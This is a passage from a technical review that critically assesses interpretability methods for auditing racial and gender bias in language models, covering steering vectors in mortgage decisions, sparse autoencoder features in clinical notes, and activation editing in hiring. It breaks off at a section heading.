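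One objection to using steering as evidence is that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this under fairly general assumptions in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they can produce only isolated points in the continuous space of activations, and adding a vector to one of these points almost never gives another.

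The proof applies to steering at any strength, so it is no particular objection to α = 40. A steered activation that no prompt can produce exactly may still lie very close to one that a prompt does produce, and have nearly the same effect on the output. The proof is more useful as the basis for Mishra and colleagues' warning that success in steering a model internally is not evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

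### Controls that did not match the size of the push

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann built new pairs in which both names came from the same racial group, computed mean-difference vectors from these pairs, and steered with them. The within-race vectors were much smaller and flipped far fewer approvals. The researchers conclude that ordinary variation between names cannot explain the main result.

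The smaller size shows that Gemma's activations differed more between the two groups of names than within either group, as one would expect if the model encodes race or something closely associated with it.

The steering half of the placebo is much weaker, because a smaller vector multiplied by the same α gives a smaller push. If a within-race vector were a quarter as long as the cross-race one, its push at α = 40 would only equal the cross-race vector's at α = 10. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already addressed this problem by rescaling vectors to a common length before comparing them, since a vector may otherwise seem to steer better just because it is longer.

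The same problem affects the cross-layer test, which the researchers present as their main methodological contribution. Steering in the late layers had not flipped decisions, although μ was longest there. To find out whether the late difference was just noise, they took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model was sensitive. They then calculated

effectiveness = flip rate with the late-layer vector / flip rate with layer 24's own vector

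using the same α for both. For layers 44 and 46 in particular, the ratio was above 1. The vector from layer 46 flipped every approval at α = 10, while layer 24's own vector needed a multiplier of about 40 to flip almost all of them.

However, the late vectors were longer. Suppose μ has a length of 300 at layer 24 and 1,200 at layer 46. Then 10 times the late vector and 40 times the local one both have a length of 12,000, and the late vector's apparent advantage comes entirely from its length. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every vector the same length and setting the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

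Even with the lengths matched, the test would only show what effect late-layer information can have at layer 24, where it never occurs in normal use. The failure of steering in the late layers is more relevant to ordinary decisions. At layer 46, α = 40 was again a push of about 40 percent, and it did not flip the approvals. This counts against the idea that any push of that size would flip them at any layer. It also suggests that the racial difference at that stage has little effect on the choice between A and B.

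Tripathy and Buckmann report no comparison with random vectors or any others of matched length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran such comparisons for mean-difference steering in four models, using multipliers no greater than 2, on behaviours such as refusing requests and agreeing with the user. For each of 109 settings, Raj tested 20 random vectors of the same length as the real one, and another 20 computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs, then rescaled to match. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the controls by close to zero.

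An average near zero can be misleading because control vectors that push in opposite directions cancel out. Raj therefore also compared each real vector with its own set of controls. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors in 105 of the 109 settings, but beat the 97.5th percentile of the label-shuffled vectors in only 79. In the other 30, at least one shuffled vector did about as well as the real one, or better.

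Mean-difference steering can thus be specific to what the vector represents, and the mortgage result may well be too. But a researcher cannot assume this specificity for a particular vector, especially when steering at a much larger multiple of the natural difference. In the mortgage experiment, the equivalent control would be to swap the "Black" and "White" labels in a random half of the pairs, recompute μ, rescale it to the length of the original μ and steer again. This test takes little compute and would be more informative than the existing placebo.

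### Qwen, Llama and the search for race features

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models made equally favourable decisions for the two sets of names, and the raw length of μ grew across the layers in both, but the steering results did not replicate as well.

In Qwen, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of what happened in Gemma, and it worked in later layers. The researchers take this to mean that each model suppresses racial information in its own way. That could be right, since models do differ in which group they favour. But if steering's effect on A and B has little to do with race, the sign of that effect could easily differ between models, which would also explain the reversal. The experiments covered only two models and had no size-matched controls, so they can't rule out either explanation.

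In Llama, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model would more often have written something else. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute this to the model's smaller scale and caution against taking it as a sign of robustness. Flips need to be checked against this combined probability because the experiment blocks every token except A and B, so even a badly disrupted model has to return what looks like a mortgage decision. Tripathy and Buckmann also plotted the combined probability for Gemma but do not discuss it in their results.

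They also looked for representations of race in Gemma using sparse autoencoders at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they used a regression to test whether its activation differed between Black- and White-associated names after accounting for credit score, income, loan details and county. None of the features that differed most had a recognisable connection to race.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that racial information is spread over many features, or that their SAEs, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. An SAE also reconstructs activations only approximately, so a difference of about 1 percent could easily be lost in the error. Or the vector may mix several things that vary with the names, such as social class or how the names split into tokens. The SAE result therefore leaves it uncertain what the steering vector represents, although the researchers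 treat steering as a way to detect what SAEs miss.

### Steering within the normal range

Steering can be a more convincing audit method if it keeps a concept within its normal range. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) scale their vectors so that multipliers from −1 to 1 cover the concept's range in a set of validation texts. They remove explicit mentions of gender or race from the prompt, subtract the activation's existing component along the vector, and then add the vector at 11 evenly spaced strengths. They measure the model's sensitivity to the concept as the slope of the output against the multiplier.

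In one test, Llama-3.1-8B rated the credit risk of 1,000 loan applicants. Changing the stated gender made less than 1 percentage point of difference, but steering produced a 5-point higher score for men on predictions of bad credit. On university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly showed little bias, so steering does not indicate bias on every task.

Their courtroom task is harder to interpret. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based only on one sentence the defendant had said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. The researchers compared two output tests with two steering vectors, one computed from texts in the two dialects and the other from texts in which people wrote as members of a racial group. Results are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

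| Model | Dialect changed in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (a legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues point out that the two steering vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the output tests sometimes conflict. But two internal measures can agree and still both be wrong about a model's decisions. Every model convicted less often when the prompt described the defendant as Black, and three of the four convicted slightly less often when the defendant spoke African American Language. Steering indicated the opposite bias in all of these cases. An auditor who relied on it would expect those three models to be harsher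 on such speakers than they were in the test.

The researchers' evidence is stronger for gender. They report that an output test using inputs with strong implicit gender cues revealed bias that the standard test had missed, which is consistent with the steering results. This suggests that steering could help auditors decide where to look for gaps in real outputs. However, a steering change within the normal range for strongly gendered sentences may be larger than any change a loan application would produce.

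### The case for treating suppressed information as a risk

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that a lender should worry about racial information inside a model even when its decisions are fair. They compare Gemma to the earlier loan model with two components that cancel out, and say Gemma stays fair only as long as that information is suppressed. In separate experiments, they found they could undo Gemma's fair behaviour.

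Anyone with enough control over a model that can tell two sets of names apart can make it treat them differently, whether or not it ever associated one set with bad credit. A successful steering experiment is therefore a practical reason for a bank to keep testing a model after deployment and to control who can alter it, but it is less persuasive as evidence that the model was already biased.

The researchers want regulators to combine output audits with internal ones. They point to the EU's AI Act, which calls for measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias. They suggest that vendors could be required to show that adding demographic vectors at critical layers does not systematically change decisions. Such a rule would need limits on the size of the added vector. Otherwise, a model that doesn't use race could fail because a large enough vector changes its answers, and a vendor could pass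 by choosing a small one. A fairer test would base the limits on the range of differences that real names produce, and compare the demographic vector with others of the same length.

A vendor might respond by trying to remove racial information from the model, but Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether that would be desirable. The information may serve legitimate purposes, and removing it may make the model worse at other things. Removal might not make the model fairer either, since Sun and colleagues found that strengthening a model's representation of race can reduce its biased word associations.

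## Sparse autoencoder features: what they reveal and what removing them changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features from ordinary text, and researchers can then search for any that respond to race or gender. They don't have to name an attribute in advance or collect texts that differ in it, as they would to build a steering vector. So far, SAEs have been better at exposing troubling associations than at removing their effects on decisions.

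### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE works on activations from one place in a model, usually the residual stream at one layer. Its encoder converts an activation x into a list of feature activations f, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The SAE learns W, c, b and the directions v, one for each feature. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training reduces

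loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term is the error in rebuilding x. The other term, weighted by λ, penalizes total feature activation, which encourages the SAE to use only a few features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in each activation. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, keeps most features at zero by giving each one a learned threshold, according to *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026).

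Suppose x is (3, 4) for a sentence about a female nurse. An SAE could rebuild it exactly from a "woman" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "nurse" feature with direction (0, 1), at activations of 3 and 4. It could also use a single "female nurse" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. Both have zero error, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the penalty can favour such combined features. Switching off a "woman" feature would then leave "female nurse" unchanged.

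### How features get their descriptions

Training gives a feature a direction but no name, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate it most and infer what it responds to. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B the ten texts that most activated a feature and ten that did not activate it, and had it write a description. They scored each description by testing whether it could be used to identify other texts that activated the feature.

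A good score for a feature's description does not show that the SAE has found a concept the model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment in which researchers froze part of an SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

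A feature's description also depends on the texts used to write it. Ahsan and Wallace checked descriptions published on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, against hospital discharge summaries from the MIMIC-III database. One Gemma-2-2B feature was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the discharge summaries it fired on heart valve replacements. Another feature, described as being about highway development, fired on text about dialysis and blood flow, including the word "bypass".

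Both original labels fit general text, where the features do fire on cars and roads. But an auditor who searched the labels for medical terms would have missed both features, and one who found them active in a patient's record would have been confused by the labels. Ahsan and Wallace therefore wrote new descriptions from clinical text before looking for features related to race.

### A feature for Black patients that also fires on cocaine

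The researchers studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using SAEs with about 16,000 features at each model's middle layer. They took one discharge summary per patient, from adults who had reported their race as Black or white, and recorded each feature's highest activation in the note. They then trained a probe to predict race from these values.

In both models, the probe's most heavily weighted feature was for African-American ethnicity. By itself, it predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient's note scores higher than a randomly chosen white patient's, so 0.5 is chance and both results are modest.

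Although only 4.3 percent of the notes mention race, the AUROC does not establish that the feature is picking up subtler clues. If a tenth of the patients were Black and only their notes mentioned race, a feature that fired only on those mentions would also score about 0.72.

The texts that activated the feature most are better evidence. Besides "Black" and "African-American", they included conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure during pregnancy). They also included cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the pattern is not unique to Gemma. These are hand-picked top examples, so we can't tell from them how often the feature activates on such words.

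The SAE was most useful for finding specific associations that the researchers could test without having to guess them first. For example, it showed that one internal unit responds to both "African-American" and "cocaine", which an audit that changed only the patient's stated race would not have revealed.

### Raising the feature

To see whether the feature affects what the models write, Ahsan and Wallace raised its activation while the models read summaries of hospital stays. If z is the feature's activation and z_max is the largest activation of any feature on that input,

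new z = z + α × z_max

They used α = 0.03 for the 2B model and 0.06 for the 9B model. The prompt told the models to state the patient's race, answer Yes or No to whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and then explain the answer. They ran the same test with features for white patients. The table gives the results for 500 summaries.

| Model | Feature raised | Answers naming that race | Change in share of "Yes" answers |
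|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | 100% | +51 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | 78% | +80 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | White | 100% | +9 points |

Tuning partly explains the increases. The researchers chose the strength α on 100 other summaries, scoring each value by the share of "Yes" answers divided by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This score favours strengths that produce many "Yes" answers. Still, raising the white features made the models name a white patient without making them predict much more belligerence, so assigning a race does not by itself explain the result.

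Ahsan and Wallace's experiment gives good evidence that raising the feature can influence predictions of violence, but weaker evidence about how the models would treat an actual Black patient. They describe the experiment as changing only race, but the feature also fires on gunshot wounds and trouble with the police, so raising it may have had the same effect as adding a violent incident to the note. They could have checked by writing "African-American" into the summaries and asking the same question, but they report no such comparison for belligerence.

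The models' reasoning never contained words such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one case, the 2B model changed its answer from No to Yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. This agrees with what Arcuschin and colleagues found about loan decisions. But the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, so it could only justify a choice they had already made. A model that reasons before answering might mention race more often.

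### Removing it from invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace then tried switching the feature off. They had the models invent short case descriptions of patients with a given condition, including their race, and counted how many of 500 patients were Black. For comparison, they left the feature on and added an instruction to avoid demographics that solely reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Model | Share of Black patients, original | With the instruction | With the feature removed |
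|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. Some of the reduction may come from the SAE itself, because the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of them. Running the models on the reconstruction with every feature left in would have measured that effect.

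### Removing it from clinical decisions

For more realistic tasks, the researchers used real hospital summaries and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of medical scenarios in which the patient should always receive pain relief. They made matched pairs by stating that the patient was Black in one version and white in the other. They then measured the margin, which is the logit of Yes minus the logit of No.

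This time they used the clinical descriptions to select more features related to race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model, and set them all to zero.

| Task | Model | Racial gap in the margin before removal (Black minus white) | Average change in the margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
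| Pain relief | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain relief | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The largest, 0.51, would raise a 50 percent chance of Yes to 62 percent. On pain relief, the smaller model favoured Black patients, while the larger one favoured white patients.

The last column describes the whole margin, not the racial gap. A margin could fall by 3 percent, from 2.00 to 1.94, while the gap between Black and white versions closed completely or stayed the same. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids (about a tenth of its original size) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (about a sixth), and did not change in the other three cases. Removing race features from five consecutive layers made hardly any difference.

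Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race did better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five cases. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer Yes for white patients. A hospital choosing between these two remedies would do better with the prompt instruction, provided it tested each task separately.

### Is race entangled with medicine?

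Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be fairly localized when a model invents a patient, but more spread out and entangled with clinical concepts when it reads a complex record. If so, removing only the features labelled as racial would leave much of the racial information in place, but removing clinical features as well would damage the model's medical judgement. The label on a hypertension feature also gives an auditor little help in working out whether the feature is a proxy for race.

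This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, and complexity is not the only difference between the tasks. When a model invents a patient, the measured output is the patient's race, so a feature that makes the model write "Black" will affect it directly. In the clinical tasks, race is part of the input and the output is a medical judgement. By the middle layer, attention heads may also have carried the influence of the word "African-American" to other positions, in a form the race features do not capture.

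Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found independent evidence that racial information is spread out. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, they trained probes on three other models using sentences from MIMIC-III. The probe directions for Black patients corresponded to words like "African" when notes stated the patient's race, but to words like "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when notes only hinted at it through a language or country. For white patients, the directions from indirect mentions pointed to Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in that group.

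Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect hints. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons tied to explicit racial labels eliminated the models' most common error in the cases tested, but reversing neurons tied to countries and languages removed only part of it. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network can compensate when indirect cues are disrupted, which supports the idea that the information is dispersed. But here too the intervention worked best on explicit labels, and the models' task was to name a race. The study did not test diagnosis or treatment.

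Gender may be easier to isolate than race, so a method that works for gender may not work for race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that gender information was highly localized in the MLP layers of three models and that they could reliably change it by patching.

### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

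*Sparse Feature Circuits* did much to raise hopes that removing features could reduce bias. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

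SHIFT first uses gradients, much like those in IG², to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. This produced a list of 67 features. The researchers read texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data, without needing examples of male nurses or female professors.

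| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender (50% is ideal) | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing neurons did much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. A later paper, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), used SAEs trained for the subject matter and improved accuracy in classifying professions by a further 1.7 percent.

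But the task turned out to be easy. A follow-up post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, reports that removing just 10 features right after the model looks up its word vectors gave 85.6 percent accuracy. Those features can respond only to individual tokens, since no attention head has yet combined information from different words. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier gave 93.7 percent, with 89.2 percent for the group with the lowest accuracy. That classifier used an earlier layer than SHIFT's did, and at SHIFT's layer deleting the words gave only 86.5 percent.

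A commenter on the post accepted that deleting words could match SHIFT here, and suggested that SHIFT may have worked only because it effectively deleted those words. The commenter added that SHIFT can still expose a shortcut nobody has thought of, whereas deleting gendered words requires already knowing about gender. The clinical results fit this account. The SAE exposed an association with cocaine, which a list of racial terms would not include, but removing features labelled as racial had little effect when race could affect the answer in other ways.

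SHIFT also became the basis of a benchmark for comparing SAEs. Researchers train a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where every doctor is male, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they remove the relevant features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score fell during training for two of four SAEs, which would mean that training made them worse. In a synthetic test where Chanin knew the true features, an SAE built from those features ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. The problem is with the benchmark rather than SHIFT, but it leaves less evidence that SAEs good at removing one shortcut will be good at removing others.

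### Anthropic's steering study and its side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured how bias scores changed when researchers strengthened or weakened features the company had already found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views and tested each one on every benchmark, which could reveal effects they weren't looking for.

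One feature fired on discussions of gender bias. Changing its steering factor from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score on BBQ by 10 percent. The same change also raised the age bias score by 13 percent, although the feature does not necessarily fire on text about age. Similarly, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points.

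Anthropic explains that researchers name features after the texts that activate them, which doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. If a feature fires on articles about discrimination, researchers can't tell from its description whether it would make a model more careful about discrimination or more likely to bring up the stereotypes those articles describe.

Turning up either of two other features, "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent. These features may only have made the model answer "unknown" more often, which also lowers a BBQ bias score. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy, which fits this explanation, but the multiple-perspectives feature did not.

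The study sampled only ten answers per question, which makes its measurements of small changes unreliable, and it covered 29 features out of millions. In a limited comparison, prompts affected the intended topics about as much as steering did and had about as many side effects.

Later results for feature steering are mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse safe ones and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that SAE features controlled a model's reasoning strategies 15 percent better on average than ordinary steering vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name the features, and came close to the performance of LoRA, a lightweight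 form of fine-tuning, on a benchmark where SAEs had previously lost to simple methods. Choosing features by their effects may therefore solve part of the problem Anthropic found, though none of these three studies measured demographic bias.

### Why a missing feature proves little

A model may represent race even if an auditor finds no feature for it in an SAE, because SAEs can miss information that is present in the model's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test on a transformer trained to predict chess moves, where SAE features can be checked against the known position of every piece. Linear probes recovered properties of the board from the transformer's activations with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The best SAE features scored 0.48, missing about half of the information.

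Sometimes an SAE has a suitable feature that fails to fire. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces this to the sparsity penalty. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already encodes its first letter. In the "female nurse" example, a feature for women might likewise fire on most text about women and look convincing to anyone who reads its top examples, but not fire on text about female nurses.

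An attribute can also be spread across several features. In GPT-2, researchers found a simple two-way distinction about word order split among at least ten features, each active on its own small and puzzling set of prompts. Someone reading those features one at a time would not have recognised what they had in common.

Then there is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives a fitted curve for the share of variation left unexplained:

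unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

With 16,384 features, the unexplained share of the variation is about 31 percent. Ahsan and Wallace used an SAE of this size at the same layer in their larger model, although they applied it to an instruction-tuned version. Adding features lowers the unexplained share, but never below 18.6 percent on this curve. The missing variation may have little effect on decisions, but it is large enough to hide a small racial difference.

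Ahsan and Wallace could not find a feature in the middle layers that fired only on "white" as a race. The candidates also fired on phrases like "white blood cell". In later layers, they found features that could make the models describe a patient as white, which a search limited to the middle layers would have missed.

A simple way to check whether an SAE has missed information about race is to train an ordinary probe on the same activations. If the probe predicts race well on new texts but the SAE has no recognisable race feature, the SAE has missed that information. This may have happened in the mortgage experiment, where Tripathy and Buckmann found no such feature.

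## Removing a demographic direction: experiments on hiring decisions

In the clinical study, a simple instruction reduced racial gaps more than switching off race features did. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite in hiring. Their instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts became realistic, but an edit to the models' activations cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points. To make the edit, they found a direction along which two groups' activations differ and moved every applicant's activations to the same position along it.

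### From repeated projections to a single one

Removing a demographic direction is a form of concept erasure, which changes activations so that a probe can no longer predict an attribute from them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. They trained a linear probe to predict gender, removed the direction it relied on from every vector, and repeated the process with a new probe. On word embeddings, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network could still predict gender with 85 percent accuracy.

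Each round also removes anything else along the same direction. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied 300 probes to BERT's vectors for biographies, the typical gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the mean difference hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did.

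Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

edited x = x − W⁻¹PW(x − average x)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that separates the groups, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. On the biographies, removing that part cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. Even when the groups have equal averages across all biographies, female and male nurses, for example, can still differ, and a new classifier can learn to use those differences.

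### Affine concept editing

The simplest way to erase a direction is to set an activation's component along it to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from zero, so zero is not a neutral value. Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves the component to a chosen reference point. They used one group's average as the reference, while Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint between the two groups.

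Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a set of invented decision scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, which signal race and gender through names and pronouns. At each layer, they did the following:

1. They averaged the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation σ, and rescaled the vector to length 1. This gave the direction u = (r₊ − r₋)/σ, at unit length.
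3. They found the midpoint of the two groups' projections, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. They shifted each new activation v to that midpoint: edited v = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1.5) for Black-associated names and (1, 0.5) for White-associated ones, and the standard deviations are 2 and 0.75. The difference between the averages is (2, 1). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1.33), and rescaling to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The second component is now larger than the first because it varies less from one text to the next.

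The groups' average projections are 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 3 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the target is 2. An applicant with the activation (2.5, 1.5) has a projection of 2.7. The edit moves the activation by −0.7 along u, to (2.08, 0.94). Setting the projection to zero would have moved the activation by −2.7, leaving its projection well below both groups' averages.

This edit does not fully erase race, even for a linear probe. In the example, the group averages become (2.4, 0.7) and (1.6, 1.3), which have the same projection on u but still differ because dividing by the standard deviations turned u away from the raw difference. LEACE avoids this by undoing its rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing the raw mean difference is equivalent to LEACE when the activations already have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Karvonen and Marks's edit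 neutralises only one direction for each attribute at each layer, so a probe might still find race in other directions.

### Gaps that appeared in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested the models on 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns. They averaged the results over four instructions against bias, which they wrote or borrowed. One explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.

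These instructions worked in simple prompts, where the four open-weight models had racial gaps of 2 points or less. When the researchers added the text of Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to give brief reasoning removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent brought them back. With some individual instructions, gaps reached 15 points.

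Part of the increase may have occurred because more applicants were near the threshold in the realistic setting. Mistral recommended 86.9 percent of candidates for interview in the simple setting and 39.7 percent in the realistic one. If p is the interview rate and the margins between Yes and No follow a logistic curve, the effect of a small change in the margin is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.11 in the simple setting and 0.24 in the realistic one. The same sensitivity to names would then turn a gap of 2 points into one of about 4. This leaves most of Mistral's 11-point gap unexplained, so the added text probably made the model more sensitive to names.

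Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text did little to reduce the advantage for Black and female candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that the direction of the bias depends on when a model was released. Of the 14 models it audited, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, significantly favoured White names, by 2.12 points. Later models either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender, although the audit used short profiles without company descriptions.

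In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and human preferences. The advantages for Black and female candidates were about five times as large afterwards. This training is therefore a likely source of the bias Karvonen and Marks found, though the comparison does not show which parts of the network carry it.

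The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her technical skills would transfer from government work. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. However, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often openly discussed demographic factors on the same résumés.

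### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to the four open-weight models at every layer and every token. In every realistic setting they tested, the racial and gender gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The directions came from invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and on prompts quite unlike the ones used to build it.

The edit also worked when the only racial cue was a college. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced the gap to the same low range. As they acknowledge, a college also signals prestige and region. But removing a direction learned mainly from names would be unlikely to reduce the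 gap this much if the models were responding only to prestige.

The edit cost some accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and changed how many candidates the models recommended.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before, realistic prompts | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
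| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The MMLU losses range from 0.1 to 3.7 points. Both Gemma-3 models have unusually large activations, and setting the demographic directions to zero made the models stop giving valid answers. Moving the activations to the midpoint instead avoided this failure.

Karvonen and Marks say interview rates changed mainly because the edit corrected bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If the edit closed a 12-point racial gap by raising the rate for White candidates to the rate for Black candidates, the overall rate would rise by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6, for a total of 12. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

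### A race subspace that worked less reliably

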